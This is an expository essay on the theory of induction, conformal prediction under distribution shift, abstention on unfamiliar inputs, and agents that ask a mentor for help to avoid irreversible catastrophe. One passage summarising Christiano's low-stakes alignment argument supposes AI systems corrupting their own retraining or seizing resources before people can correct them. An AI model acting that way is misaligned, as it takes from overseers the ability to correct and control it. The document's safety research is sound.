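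Sterkenburg avoids the problem by identifying induction with the scientific method as a whole, whose rivals include horoscopes. Most people can tell these apart without a precise definition. He adds that the second premise has to be much stronger than it looks, because many weak rivals can together outweigh one strong method. Suppose 1,000 rivals all contradict science, and each has made 50 more mistakes than science has. With η = 0.1, science has 148 times the weight of any one rival, but together the rivals outweigh it by almost seven to one. For science to outweigh them by ten to one, each rival would need to have made about 92 more mistakes than science.

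Bakshi's second objection is harder to answer. It concerns what philosophers call a Goodman method, after Nelson Goodman, which has always agreed with induction but will predict the opposite starting tomorrow. Its record is identical to induction's, so if the pool contains just those two, meta-induction gives them equal weight and predicts one half. The alternating coin raised the same difficulty, since its record fits both a coin that keeps alternating and one that stops tomorrow.

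According to Bakshi, Schurz would keep such methods out of the pool because they are needlessly complex. Bakshi objects that preferring simple methods assumes something about the world, which the argument was supposed to avoid. Another response is to use fixed share, which requires the learner to track only the basic methods. Schurz cites a theorem that fixed share is optimal even against methods pieced together from the basic ones, provided the number of switches grows more slowly than the number of rounds.

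That limits the total damage from unexpected switches, but it doesn't settle what to predict tomorrow. Fixed share favours continuity because α is small, which gives more prior weight to sequences with few switches. Bakshi's objection applies to the choice of a small α too.

### What "for now" concedes

Sterkenburg accepts that the argument could justify following induction's current prediction if induction has a large enough lead over other methods. The argument can't justify a commitment to follow induction from now on, because another method might overtake it. He still considers this limited justification important, since people mainly need to know whether to trust science today.

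Schurz distinguishes two readings of this limit. If "for now" means "given the present evidence", he accepts it and points out that the same is true of every scientific theory. If it means that the justification covers only the next event, he thinks he can extend the justification by also scoring methods on predictions about the distant future.

Nobody can wait centuries for the scores, so he allows tests on past events that nobody used in designing the methods. Such tests can cover long periods, like the roughly 100,000 years between ice ages. He argues that people are justified in treating events as exchangeable if meta-induction's predictions stay about the same when past events are reordered, across many tests and with a varied enough pool of predictors. The pool has to include constant predictors, which can expose a change. For example, if an event's probability will rise from 0.1 to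 0.9 in 50 steps, a rule based on past frequency will do well over short horizons, but a rule that always expects the event will do better over long ones.

Past tests can reveal such a change only if similar changes have happened before. Schurz similarly thinks meta-induction can support "all ravens are black" only for as far ahead as people can test such predictions. To support a law that holds forever, he says, one also needs an argument that the law is the best explanation of the evidence.

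The theorem guarantees that meta-induction is optimal, but this guarantee doesn't extend to object-induction, the method that meta-induction currently favours. The two methods make the same predictions today, but that may not be enough to justify object-induction. A coin toss might agree with a careful scientific forecast, but that wouldn't justify forecasting by coin toss. The agreement has to come about for the right reason, and object-induction's success depends on regularities in the world, not on its resemblance to meta-induction.

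The coin toss is an imperfect parallel, because meta-induction favours induction on the basis of a long record, not a lucky match. Schurz also argues that people who have to act on probabilities should adopt those that meta-induction recommends. This argument supports today's prediction, even if it doesn't support induction as a method. Someone who wants the guarantee should therefore keep running meta-induction, with object-induction in the pool, instead of switching to object-induction alone.

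### Compatibility with the no-free-lunch theorems

David Wolpert's no-free-lunch theorems seem to contradict the first premise. They show that all learning methods perform equally well when averaged uniformly over all possible worlds. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) gives the example of "anti-cross-validation", which picks whichever candidate did worst on held-out data. Averaged in that way, it does as well as picking the best.

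There is no contradiction, because a regret bound compares meta-induction only with the methods in its pool. If every sequence of 0s and 1s is equally probable, the data behave like tosses of a fair coin, and every method is wrong half the time. Meta-induction then has low regret but does no better than guessing. Schurz adds that this uniform distribution gives a total probability of zero to the endless sequences in which meta-induction beats inferior methods in the long run. If anti-cross-validation turned out to work, adding it to the pool would let meta-induction follow it.

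Wolpert (2023), in *The Implications of the No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Meta-induction*, largely agrees that the results are compatible. The theorems compare methods in isolation, whereas the errors of meta-induction are correlated with those of the methods it draws on, which makes its advantage one of several known "free lunches". Wolpert adds that the theorems don't assume that all worlds are equally probable. Loosely speaking, for any two methods, as many sets of assumptions favour one as the other. He also objects that Schurz assumes all frequencies of 1s are equally probable, which conflicts with physics. But Schurz's 2020 lectures present that assumption as one of several biased options, and the regret bound doesn't use it.

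Meta-induction still depends on someone supplying good methods. Schurz describes a computer tournament in which learners that copied others did much better than those that learned for themselves. When the copiers had only one another to copy, they did worse.

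## Becoming more cautious on unfamiliar inputs

Low regret helps little when every predictor in the pool is poor, which is most likely when the data change in a new way. A system can then answer with a wider set that probably contains the truth, or abstain and leave the case to someone else. Some trained networks tend towards cautious outputs on unfamiliar inputs without being designed to, but a developer who wants a guarantee has to build the caution in.

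### Prediction sets from past errors

Conformal prediction turns the output of any predictor into a prediction set with a stated coverage. It needs a score that measures how badly a candidate answer fits the prediction. Suppose a model estimates house prices, and the score is the gap between the estimate and a candidate price. The developer computes this gap for 99 past sales that the model didn't train on. If the 90th smallest gap is $18,000, the prediction set for the next house contains every price within $18,000 of the estimate.

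Barber and Tibshirani (2025), in *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction*, give the standard proof that such a set has at least 90% coverage if the 99 old sales and the new one are exchangeable. Exchangeability means that every order is equally probable, so the new gap is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 and has a 90% chance of being one of the 90 smallest. The proof holds regardless of the model's quality, though a poor model has larger gaps and therefore wider sets.

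The argument fails when the source of the data changes. Suppose the gaps were spread evenly between $0 and $20,000 until a housing crash doubled them. The interval of $18,000 either way then covers only 45% of sales. If the developer knows how the data have shifted, reweighting the old sales can restore the coverage. Barber and Tibshirani note that for arbitrary, unknown shifts, the available guarantee is weaker and applies only to average coverage over a stream of data.

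Even with exchangeable data, the sets aren't necessarily wider for unfamiliar inputs. With this score, the interval for a mansion unlike any house in the records is as wide as the interval for an ordinary flat. If 10% of sales are unusual, coverage of 95% on ordinary sales and 45% on unusual ones averages 90%. Other scores use the model's estimate of the likely price range, so they can widen the interval for a mansion only if the model estimates a wider range there.

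### Adaptive conformal inference

Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, adjust the sets as correct answers arrive. Let α be the share of misses that the developer will accept, such as 0.1 for 90% coverage. At step t the method uses a working value α(t) instead, and the set includes every answer whose score is within the lowest 1 − α(t) of recent scores. A lower α(t) therefore gives a wider set. When the correct answer arrives, err(t) is 1 if the set missed it and 0 if not, and the next working value is

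α(t+1) = α(t) + γ(α − err(t)).

With α = 0.1 and a step size γ of 0.005, each miss lowers the working value by 0.0045 and each hit raises it by 0.0005. The changes cancel out when one set in ten misses.

This keeps the long-run share of misses close to α for any data whatever. If α(t) falls below 0, the set includes every possible answer, so it can't miss, and α(t) rises. If α(t) exceeds 1, the set is empty, so it must miss, and α(t) falls. The working value therefore always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Adding up T updates gives

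α(T+1) − α(1) = γ × (αT − number of misses).

The left side is at most max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ in either direction. Dividing by γT gives

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α(1), 1 − α(1)} + γ) / (γT).

If α(1) is also 0.1, the limit is 0.905/(0.005T). After 1,000 steps it is about 0.18, so as many as 28% of the sets could have missed. After 10,000 steps it is about 0.018, so at most 11.8% could have missed.

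A larger step size tightens the limit but makes the sets less steady. With γ = 0.05, the limit after 1,000 steps is 0.019, but α(t) falls from 0.1 to below 0 after three misses in a row, compared with 23 when γ = 0.005. Once α(t) is below 0, the set includes every answer.

Gibbs and Candès tested the smaller step size on the volatility of share prices. They show results for four of 12 stocks, chosen because a fixed α clearly failed on them. The adaptive method's coverage over two-year windows stayed within random variation of 90%. The fixed method failed to cover the volatility of Fannie Mae, a US mortgage company, during the 2008 financial crisis. They also predicted Joe Biden's 2020 vote in about 3,000 counties, ordered by time zone. The fixed method's coverage dropped sharply where the time zone changed, while the adaptive method's coverage stayed near 90%.

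The method needs each correct answer before the next prediction. Gibbs and Candès leave delayed answers as an open problem, so the lender with a two-year wait can't use the method as it stands.

### Perfect coverage from useless sets

Average coverage is easy to achieve without learning anything. A method that includes every possible answer 90% of the time and no answer 10% of the time meets a 90% coverage target exactly on any data. *Online Conformal Prediction via Universal Portfolio Algorithms* (2026) uses such a method as a baseline and calls its sets "practically useless". The baseline still beats adaptive conformal inference when the two are judged only on average coverage.

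Stricter coverage requirements don't solve the problem. *Online Conformal Prediction with Efficiency Guarantees* (2025) points out that on arbitrary data, guaranteeing coverage at every step essentially forces a method to include every answer. Requiring coverage for each individual input is too strict even when the source never changes. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) proves that if inputs vary continuously and the developer assumes nothing about their distribution, any method that meets this requirement is as uninformative as the all-or-nothing one.

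Good average coverage can also hide failures when caution matters most. If a flood forecaster's prediction sets contain the true river level on 900 calm days but miss it on 100 stormy days, its coverage is still 90%.

Bhatnagar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Improved Online Conformal Prediction via Strongly Adaptive Online Learning*, use regret to rule out the all-or-nothing method. Let s be the radius of the chosen set, meaning how far it extends either side of the prediction, and let S be the smallest radius that would have covered the truth. For 90% coverage, the loss is

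0.9 × (S − s) if the set was too small, and 0.1 × (s − S) if it was too large.

Suppose S is always 1, and the all-or-nothing method alternates between a radius of 10, which covers every answer, and a radius of 0. The loss is 0.1 × 9 = 0.9 for each large set and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 for each small one. A constant radius of 1 has zero loss, so the method's regret grows by 0.9 at every step. But low regret doesn't guarantee good coverage, so researchers have to prove both.

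### Faster reactions and their cost

A method can have low regret over a whole year and still perform badly for a month. Gibbs and Candès addressed this with a later method that, as Bhatnagar and colleagues describe it, combines several copies of the adaptive rule with different step sizes. This later method achieves near-optimal regret on intervals of one chosen length.

Bhatnagar and colleagues extended this to intervals of every length at once. Their algorithm starts a new learner at each step and gives it a limited lifetime. For example, a learner that starts at step 8 lasts twice as long as one that starts at step 12. The algorithm averages the radii of the learners still running, with more weight on those that have done well. After a sudden change, some of these learners have seen only new data. In tests on time series and on images with changing distortions, the method produced smaller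 sets and, over short periods, better coverage than earlier methods.

Liang, Ren and Chen (2026), in *Optimal training-conditional regret for online conformal prediction*, measure coverage at every step instead of averaging hits and misses. They take the probability that each set will contain the truth, given the past data, and add up how far these probabilities are from the target. The all-or-nothing method does badly on this measure because its full sets are off by 0.1 and its empty sets by 0.9, for an average of 0.18 per step. Liang and colleagues' algorithm checks for drift and updates its calibration examples when it detects any. For a score trained on separate data, they prove that no method can do better by more than a logarithmic factor, whether the data change abruptly or gradually. The proof requires the examples to be independent, unlike the guarantee for adaptive conformal inference.

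Constant correction is harmful if the data turn out to be stable. A perfectly calibrated system that misses with probability 0.1 would average 100,000 misses in a million steps, with a standard deviation of 300. Adaptive conformal inference with γ = 0.005 can never be more than 181 misses away from the target. To stay that close, it has to keep departing from the correct sets.

Gui, Barber and Ma (2026), in *The cost of enforcing long-run coverage*, work out how tight the limit can be before this happens. Suppose the share of misses over T steps must stay within a constant times T^(−β) of the target. When the data are independent draws from one distribution, the limit need not slow the rate at which a method learns the correct sets if β is at most ½, but it must if β is larger. They propose using ordinary conformal prediction and overriding it only when the next outcome could break the limit.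 The set then includes every answer if another miss would break the limit, and no answers if another hit would. In simulations of 250,000 steps, this method came closer to the ideal sets than adaptive conformal inference did under the same limit. How to keep the sets informative when the data are drifting is still an open question.

### Using unlabelled data from the new distribution

A developer with new inputs but no new labels can still learn something about coverage. In *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*, Correia and Louizos (2025) start from the fact that a classifier has a score for every possible label. If it gives a picture a probability of 0.7 for "cat", 0.2 for "dog" and 0.1 for "fox", and the score is 1 minus the probability, then the scores are 0.3, 0.8 and 0.9. The developer doesn't know the true label's score, but it must lie between 0.3 and 0.9.

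Across many new pictures, these ranges limit how far the distribution of true scores can have moved since calibration. Correia and Louizos turn this into a bound on the loss of coverage, averaged over all target levels, then reweight the old labelled examples to make the bound as small as possible. The bound can be loose because the ranges are often wide. A narrower version assumes that the classifier's probabilities are better than random guessing, which was true in most of their tests but would not be if every "cat" suddenly became a "dog".

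Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, treat the two kinds of change separately. They estimate the covariate shift by training a classifier to tell old inputs from new ones, and use its output to reweight the old examples. They can't estimate the change in P(y|x) from unlabelled inputs, so the developer has to assume a limit on it and aim for higher coverage to allow for it. The developer can, for example, state the limit as a total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. If that distance is at most 0.05, aiming for 95% coverage guarantees 90%. If it could be more than 0.1, only a set containing every possible answer is certain to reach 90%.

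A learner can also request a few labels. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), the learner either gives a prediction set or requests the correct answer, and it sees only the answers it requests. The method controls both the coverage and how often the learner makes requests, on any stream of data. Such requests are a simple form of asking a supervisor for help.

### Permission to abstain

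Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, study a classifier that may abstain on test inputs of any kind, including inputs that an adversary has chosen. Their learner receives n labelled examples from a distribution P and n unlabelled inputs from a distribution Q, which may have nothing in common with P. The correct rule belongs to a hypothesis class of VC dimension d and doesn't change. With probability at least 1 − δ, two limits hold:

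- the learner misclassifies at most a share 2ε of inputs from Q, and
- it abstains on at most a share ε of inputs from P,

where ε = √(8d ln(2n)/n) + 8 ln(16/δ)/n.

Abstentions under Q have no fixed limit, because a learner that receives only unfamiliar inputs may have to abstain on all of them. The share of inputs from Q on which it abstains is at most ε plus the total variation distance between P and Q.

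The algorithm trains a classifier h in the usual way. It then looks for another classifier in the class that agrees with h on every training example but disagrees with it on more than a fraction ε of the test inputs. It abstains on the inputs where the two disagree, and repeats the search on the remaining inputs until no such classifier exists. Each round removes more than a fraction ε of the test inputs, so there are fewer than 1/ε rounds.

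The correct rule is in the class and agrees with h on the training examples. If h were wrong on more than a share ε of the remaining test inputs, the correct rule would be one of the classifiers the algorithm searches for, and the search would continue. The algorithm also never abstains on a training example, so it rarely abstains on new inputs from the same source.

The learner needs the unlabelled test inputs because, without them, an adversary could find one input that the classifier accepts and gets wrong, and submit it repeatedly. A similar problem can arise naturally, as in Goldwasser and colleagues' example of a system that is trained on lung scans from before 2019 and then used on patients with COVID-19. Each scan might look normal by itself, but many similar scans together are suspicious. The learner therefore needs its test inputs in batches, though a daily check can still catch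 errors after they happen.

They tested a simpler version on handwritten letters, training one classifier to tell old inputs from new ones and abstaining on those that were clearly new. The training letters were all lower-case. In one test, half the inputs were capitals, and in another, half were near-copies of letters the main classifier had misread. The method kept errors low in both tests while still accepting most familiar letters. SelectiveNet decides when to abstain without seeing the test inputs. In the test with capitals, its error rate was only 0.8% on the letters it accepted, but it failed on the near-copies.

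The theoretical guarantee needs a lot of data. With d = 10, δ = 0.05 and n = 100,000 examples, it allows errors on 20% of new inputs and abstentions on 10% of familiar ones. With 10 million examples, these limits fall to 2.3% and 1.2%. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, for some hypothesis classes, no method can improve on the rate √(d/n) by more than logarithmic factors. Halving the limits therefore takes about four times as much data, whereas ordinary learning without noise takes about twice as much.

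### The price of abstaining

A system that always abstains never makes a mistake, but it is useless. Even a sensible-looking policy, such as abstaining whenever the training data leave the answer open, can lead to this. Suppose the hypothesis class contains every rule that answers yes for at most one number, and all the training examples are noes, so the classifier always answers no. Any new number could be the exception, so the system will abstain on every new number, although at most one of them can be a yes. Kalai and Kanade (2021), in *Towards optimally abstaining from prediction with OOD test examples*, warn that this can happen even when the test inputs come from the training distribution.

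Their remedy is to charge a fixed price c for each abstention, where a mistake costs 1. The algorithm chooses the abstentions that minimise the worst total cost under any rule that fits the training data. In the example, with 1,000 different test numbers and c = 0.1, abstaining on all of them costs 100 and answering all of them costs at most 1. The algorithm therefore answers. In general, its expected cost per input is at most

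c × (total variation distance between P and Q) + 2d log₂(3n)/n.

With d = 10, n = 100,000, c = 0.1 and a distance of 0.2, this is 0.024, about a quarter of the loss from always abstaining. The guarantee is tighter than Goldwasser and colleagues' because it limits only the total loss on the new inputs, not abstentions on the old ones.

The burden of abstaining is rarely constant. If a hospital system abstains on 20% of 10,000 scans, radiologists have 2,000 more to read, and the last patients in the queue may wait longest. The burden can also fall unevenly. Goldwasser and colleagues warn that a system may abstain more often on groups that are rare in its training data, and that developers may use abstention instead of collecting representative data.

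### Who decides what is unfamiliar

A deeper objection is that any measure of unfamiliarity depends on assumptions about how to generalise. A cow on a beach is familiar to a system that compares shapes but unfamiliar to one that compares landscapes. Choosing between these comparisons means deciding which differences matter, which is the same problem the predictor has to solve.

The methods in this area all make such a choice. Goldwasser and colleagues' algorithm abstains where classifiers in a chosen class disagree, so a different class can lead to different abstentions. If the class contained every possible rule, the training data would not determine the answer to any new input. Adaptive conformal inference requires a choice of score. When Gibbs and Candès predicted share-price volatility, coverage stayed near 90% if they measured errors relative to the predicted volatility, but varied much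 more if they used the raw errors. The relative score worked better because relative errors were more stable over time, a fact about markets that did not come from the method itself.

Measures based only on inputs also miss changes in P(y|x), so a system that relies on them keeps answering even when every input once labeled "cat" should now be labeled "dog". Goldwasser and colleagues exclude this case by assuming that the correct labeling rule stays the same.

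As the objection shows, caution requires assumptions, but they can be weaker than those required for a single confident answer. To abstain well, a learner needs a class of rules that contains the correct one, but it doesn't have to identify that rule. Adaptive conformal inference requires even weaker assumptions, provided the correct answers keep arriving. A badly chosen score can make its prediction sets too wide, or too narrow at the wrong times, but the long-run average coverage still approaches the target.

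## What to do when a mistake cannot be undone

Caution matters most when a wrong answer would do permanent harm. Retraining on recent data and keeping regret low both depend on a system surviving its mistakes and learning from them. A self-driving car can't make up for a fatal crash by driving well afterwards.

Small chances of irreparable harm add up quickly. A system with a 0.1% chance of causing such harm at each step has an excellent average record, but its chance of completing 1,000 steps without causing any is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%.

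| Chance of catastrophe per step | Gets through 100 steps | 1,000 steps | 10,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% |
| 0.001% | 99.9% | 99% | 90% |

A learner with low regret can still make a fatal mistake. Suppose a learner uses exponential weights to combine ten predictors, and each mistake it makes beyond those of the best predictor has a 1% chance of being fatal. Over 1,000 rounds, its regret limit allows about 34 of these extra mistakes. If it makes them all, it has a 71% chance of surviving them. Over 10,000 rounds, the limit rises to 107 and the chance of survival falls to 34%.

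Trial and error alone can also cause a permanent loss. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) describes an agent (a system that chooses actions) that earns a reward of 1 per step as long as it takes action a. If it ever takes action b, it falls into a trap and earns 0 forever. In a second environment, the two actions swap roles. An agent that doesn't know which environment it is in can't find out without risking the trap, so no learning method does well in both.

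### When no single decision matters much

For many systems, ordinary retraining is enough. Paul Christiano, who researches how to make AI systems act as people intend, argues in *Low stakes alignment* that distribution shift isn't a serious problem when people care very little about any small number of decisions. In this setting, only average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain matters. When the inputs change, the system performs badly until retraining corrects it, but the total harm is small.

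Let ρ be the most that one decision can change the value of the overall outcome, and let k be the number of decisions the system makes before it can learn from new data. Christiano's goal is that over T decisions, the system should fall short of an ideal one by a total of order

ρk√T.

Christiano's argument measures how much each decision worsens the outcome, assuming the ideal system makes all later decisions. These amounts add up exactly to the total shortfall, so a developer can treat the decisions one at a time, as in ordinary online learning. Standard training provably achieves a limit of this form if the loss is convex. Neural networks don't meet that condition, and Christiano gives only informal reasons to expect something similar for them.

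If the constant is 1, the limit for a million decisions worth at most $1 each, with a delay of 100 decisions, is $100,000, or 10 cents per decision. Over 100 million decisions, the limit per decision falls to 1 cent. But if one decision could destroy everything at stake, ρ would equal that entire value, and the limit would guarantee nothing. Slow feedback also weakens the limit. A lender that makes 1,000 loans a month and waits two years to learn who defaults has a delay k of about 24,000 decisions.

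The argument also fails if AI systems can corrupt their own retraining or seize resources before people can correct them. Christiano imagines a low-stakes world with so many safeguards that any big change takes thousands of small steps. Even there, conditions could deteriorate if people couldn't tell whether each step was good, because retraining would then reinforce bad decisions.

### Asking a mentor

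When one decision can be fatal, an agent needs a way to learn about an action without trying it. In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) let the agent ask a mentor, such as a doctor supervising a medical system or a backup driver in an automated car.

At each step t, the agent receives an input xₜ and either chooses an action yₜ or asks the mentor, who shows it what to do. The payoff μₜ(xₜ, yₜ) is the probability of avoiding catastrophe in that step, given that none has happened yet. The product of the payoffs is therefore the probability of avoiding catastrophe throughout. If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, the agent's regret is

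R = Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, π(xₜ)) − Πₜ μₜ(xₜ, yₜ).

If the mentor would have a 99% chance of avoiding catastrophe and the agent has a 95% chance, the regret is 0.04. Plaut and colleagues want the expected regret to approach zero as the planned number of steps T grows. This is much stricter than the usual goal, which only requires the average regret per step to approach zero. They also want the share of steps at which the agent asks for help to approach zero. The agent never observes the payoffs, because in practice people see whether a catastrophe happened, not how probable it was.

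The agent also needs some basis for applying the mentor's answers to new inputs. Plaut and colleagues assume what they call local generalisation:

|μₜ(x, π(x)) − μₜ(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

The left side is how much safety changes when the action the mentor chose for x′ is applied to x. The right side is the distance between the two inputs, multiplied by a constant L. For example, if L is 0.01 per millimetre, reusing a doctor's decision about a 3.0 mm spot on an X-ray for a 3.1 mm spot lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most 0.001.

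This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of inputs on which an agent asks its mentor for help falls to zero, its expected regret approaches 1 in the worst case, meaning that the mentor is certain to avoid catastrophe while the agent is almost certain to cause one. The result holds even if the inputs are drawn independently from one fixed distribution and the agent knows L and every input in advance.

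The proof uses inputs between 0 and 1, split into equal sections. In each section, one of two actions is safe and the other is slightly dangerous, and learning which is which in one section doesn't help the agent in any other. With L = 1 and 10,000 sections, the wrong action has at most a 1 in 20,000 chance of causing a catastrophe. But an agent that asks 1,000 questions in a million steps learns about at most 1,000 sections. In the others it has to guess, and it guesses wrong about half the time. Its chance of getting through all million steps without a catastrophe is at most about 1 in 77,000.

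### A mentor whose rule is learnable

The agent can succeed if the mentor's rule belongs to a known hypothesis class that is simple enough to learn. For two possible actions, either of these conditions is enough:

- The class has a finite Littlestone dimension d. This is the largest number of mistakes that an adversary can force on the best learner, if the learner sees each correct answer and some rule in the class fits them all. The inputs can then be anything.
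- The class has a finite VC dimension d and the inputs are smoothed, which means that no set of inputs is ever more than 1/σ times as probable as it would be under a uniform distribution.

The rules that answer 1 for every number above some cut-off show why the second condition needs smoothing. Their VC dimension is 1, but their Littlestone dimension is infinite. An adversary can always choose a number between the highest number known to get a 0 and the lowest known to get a 1, then declare the learner's guess wrong. Smoothing stops the adversary from aiming at an ever narrower gap, but the distribution can still change at every step, even in response to what the agent does.

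If the inputs have n dimensions, the expected regret is at most of order

(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

without the σ under the first condition. The algorithm combines exponential weights with a check for unfamiliar inputs:

1. Approximate the hypothesis class by a finite list of rules and give each rule the same weight.
2. At random steps, with probability p, ask the mentor and reduce the weight of every rule that disagrees with the answer.
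3. At other steps, pick a rule at random in proportion to its weight and see which action it proposes.
4. Look for a stored input, within a set distance of the new one, for which the mentor chose that same action. If there is one, take the action. If not, ask the mentor and store the answer.

The weights limit how often the agent disagrees with the mentor, and the distance check limits how much risk each disagreement adds. For a million steps, one-dimensional inputs and L = 1, the algorithm sets p at 10% and the maximum distance at 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent then disagrees with the mentor about 100 times. Each disagreement adds at most 0.0001 to the chance of catastrophe, so the total is at most about 1%. If the agent plans for a billion steps, it uses a maximum distance of 0.000001 and disagrees about 1,000 times, but the limit on the total falls to about 0.1%.

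### Actions with lasting effects

This model compares the agent and the mentor on the same inputs, so it can't penalise an agent for reaching a situation that the mentor would have avoided. Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, remove this limitation. In their extended model, each action affects the next state, the agent can't return from some states, and nobody resets it. They compare the total reward of the agent and the mentor when both start in the same state but their paths can then diverge. If the mentor's first action leads to a reward of 1 at every later step and the agent's leads to 0, the agent's regret from those steps is T − 1, even if no later action could have helped.

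The algorithm has the same basic design. Local generalisation must now also cover the effects of actions, so an action that the mentor chose in a similar state must lead to nearly the same distribution of next states as the mentor's choice in the current state. Departing from the mentor's choice then shifts the distribution of later states only slightly. This shift can affect the reward at every remaining step, so the regret in total reward can be up to T + 1 times the upper bound on the total danger the agent adds. Because that bound approaches zero as T grows, the average regret per step does too.

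The main drawback is the number of questions the agent asks, which is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)) over T steps with n-dimensional inputs. With one-dimensional inputs, the agent needs 16 times as many steps to halve the share at which it asks a question. With ten dimensions, it needs about four million times as many. The paper suggests starting with a set of recorded decisions, so that the mentor doesn't have to cover the whole range of inputs through live questions.

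### Bayesian delegation and pessimism

Kosoy's agent judges safety by what the mentor might do rather than by distance. It starts with a finite list of hypotheses, each describing the environment and the mentor's behaviour. The mentor must never enter a trap, and in every state it must have at least a small chance of taking the best long-term action.

The agent regularly picks a hypothesis at random, weighted by current probability, and follows the best plan for it. Before each action, it checks whether the mentor might take that action under every remaining hypothesis. If so, the action must be safe, because the mentor never enters traps. Otherwise the agent delegates the choice to the mentor and observes the result. Each delegation gives information about which hypothesis is true, which limits how many delegations the agent needs. The agent also drops hypotheses that become too improbable,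 so there is a small chance that it drops the true one and enters a trap.

With Kosoy's method, the agent's average reward approaches the best possible even if the mentor picks at random among safe actions. Plaut and colleagues guarantee only that their agents do nearly as well as the mentor. However, Kosoy's proof requires a finite number of states, and its bound on regret grows at least 1,000-fold when the number of hypotheses rises from 10 to 1,000.

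*Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020) describes an agent that can consider infinitely many models of the world and doesn't need any state to recur. The agent keeps just enough of the most probable models for their combined probability to exceed a chosen level β, such as 95%. It follows the plan with the highest worst-case reward across these models. It defers to a mentor if every plan has a worst-case reward of zero, and sometimes if the mentor seems likely to do much better. Over time, the agent does at least as well as the mentor and defers less and less often.

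This pessimism discourages the agent from doing anything unprecedented. Suppose E is an event that has never happened. Among the agent's models is a twin of the true one, identical until E happens but with zero reward forever afterwards. Until E happens, no evidence can distinguish the two, so the twin's probability stays at a constant fraction c of the true model's. If β is high enough, the agent keeps considering the twin, in which causing E leads to the worst possible outcome. The probability that the agent ever causes E for the first time is at most

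(1 − β)/(c·w),

where w is the true model's initial probability. If c and w are both 0.01, reducing this to 1% requires a β of 0.999999.

The developer doesn't have to foresee E or know how to describe it, as long as one of the agent's models detects it. The twin resembles the Goodman methods that Schurz wanted to exclude from the pool, but Cohen and Hutter's agent needs such models because they represent the possibility that something new will be disastrous.

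Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, achieve a similar effect more simply. The true rewards lie between 0 and 1, but the agent's starting assumptions allow for a reward of −M, where M is large. If the chance of getting −M forever is p, the agent's expected reward is at most 1 − (M + 1)p. The agent defers to a mentor whenever this expectation is −1 or lower, so with M = 999, p = 0.2% is enough to make it defer. It also follows mentors at random times, less and less often, to learn strategies it might otherwise miss.

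They prove that the agent's optimising part never causes an event before a mentor does if M is at least 2^(K+C), where K is the length in bits of the shortest program that recognises the event and C is a constant. Each additional bit of program length doubles the required M. They also prove that the number of steps at which the agent does noticeably worse than the best mentor grows only slightly faster than T^(2/3), whereas Cohen and Hutter don't give a rate.

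Neither kind of pessimism distinguishes good novelty from bad. A new cure is as unprecedented as a new kind of accident, so Ebtekar and Cohen acknowledge that their agent can't achieve some things that its mentors can't. Their ideal agent can't be computed, and Cohen and Hutter's agent is practical only with very simple models.

Approximating such an agent can undermine its safety. *Approximate Universal Prediction under Interaction* (Suwandi, 2026) shows that a low average error in training can conceal large errors in rare cases. Suppose one kind of environment supplies 1% of the training data, and a certain action occurs in 1% of cases there. An agent that meets this environment and always takes this action could face errors up to 10,000 times the training average. A planner makes this worse by favouring actions whose value the model overestimates. The errors can also affect how early the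 agent defers. Adding a safety margin so that the agent defers earlier could compensate, but accuracy on familiar actions doesn't show how large the margin should be.

### Whether the mentor is reliable

A mentor with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe per step has a 37% chance of avoiding one for 1,000 steps. An agent with zero regret could do just as badly. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe.

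Choosing safe actions is easier than recognising every dangerous one. Cohen and Hutter note that a supervisor may fail to recognise that a sequence of actions leads to disaster, even if the supervisor would never have taken those actions. But a mentor who takes over must start from the situation the agent is already in, a difficulty that Ebtekar and Cohen leave for further study. For example, a backup driver who never enters a bend too fast may have no safe option after taking over a car that has already done so.

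Plaut and colleagues assume that the mentor follows a fixed rule, so stored answers stay correct. Stored answers can become wrong under concept drift, as when a patient builds up resistance to a drug and last year's dose no longer works. A developer could include the date in the input, but old cases would then become less and less similar to new ones, and the agent would have to keep asking the mentor questions.

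A long record of the mentor's decisions, including takeovers at short notice, would be good evidence that the mentor is reliable. If n independent decisions passed without a catastrophe, the chance of catastrophe per decision is below about 3/n, with 95% confidence. A 99% chance of getting through 1,000 steps without a catastrophe requires a risk of at most about 1 in 100,000 per step, so the record would need about 300,000 decisions. These should come from the kinds of cases in which the agent will ask for help, which are hard to collect in advance because they are unfamiliar by design.

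### Whether similar inputs are similarly safe

Local generalisation fails if a small change in the input causes a jump in danger. If the danger of cancer rises abruptly for spots larger than 3 mm, the right decision for a 3.0 mm spot may be wrong for a 3.1 mm one. Plaut and colleagues (2025) reply that a better description of the spots would place these two far apart. The agent doesn't need the full description, but it does need exact distances based on it. They compare this to having a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which remains an open problem. As with the cow on a beach, someone has to decide which differences matter.

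In the extreme case where any departure from the mentor's action is fatal, Plaut and colleagues prove that avoiding catastrophe is impossible, even with a finite VC dimension and smoothed inputs.

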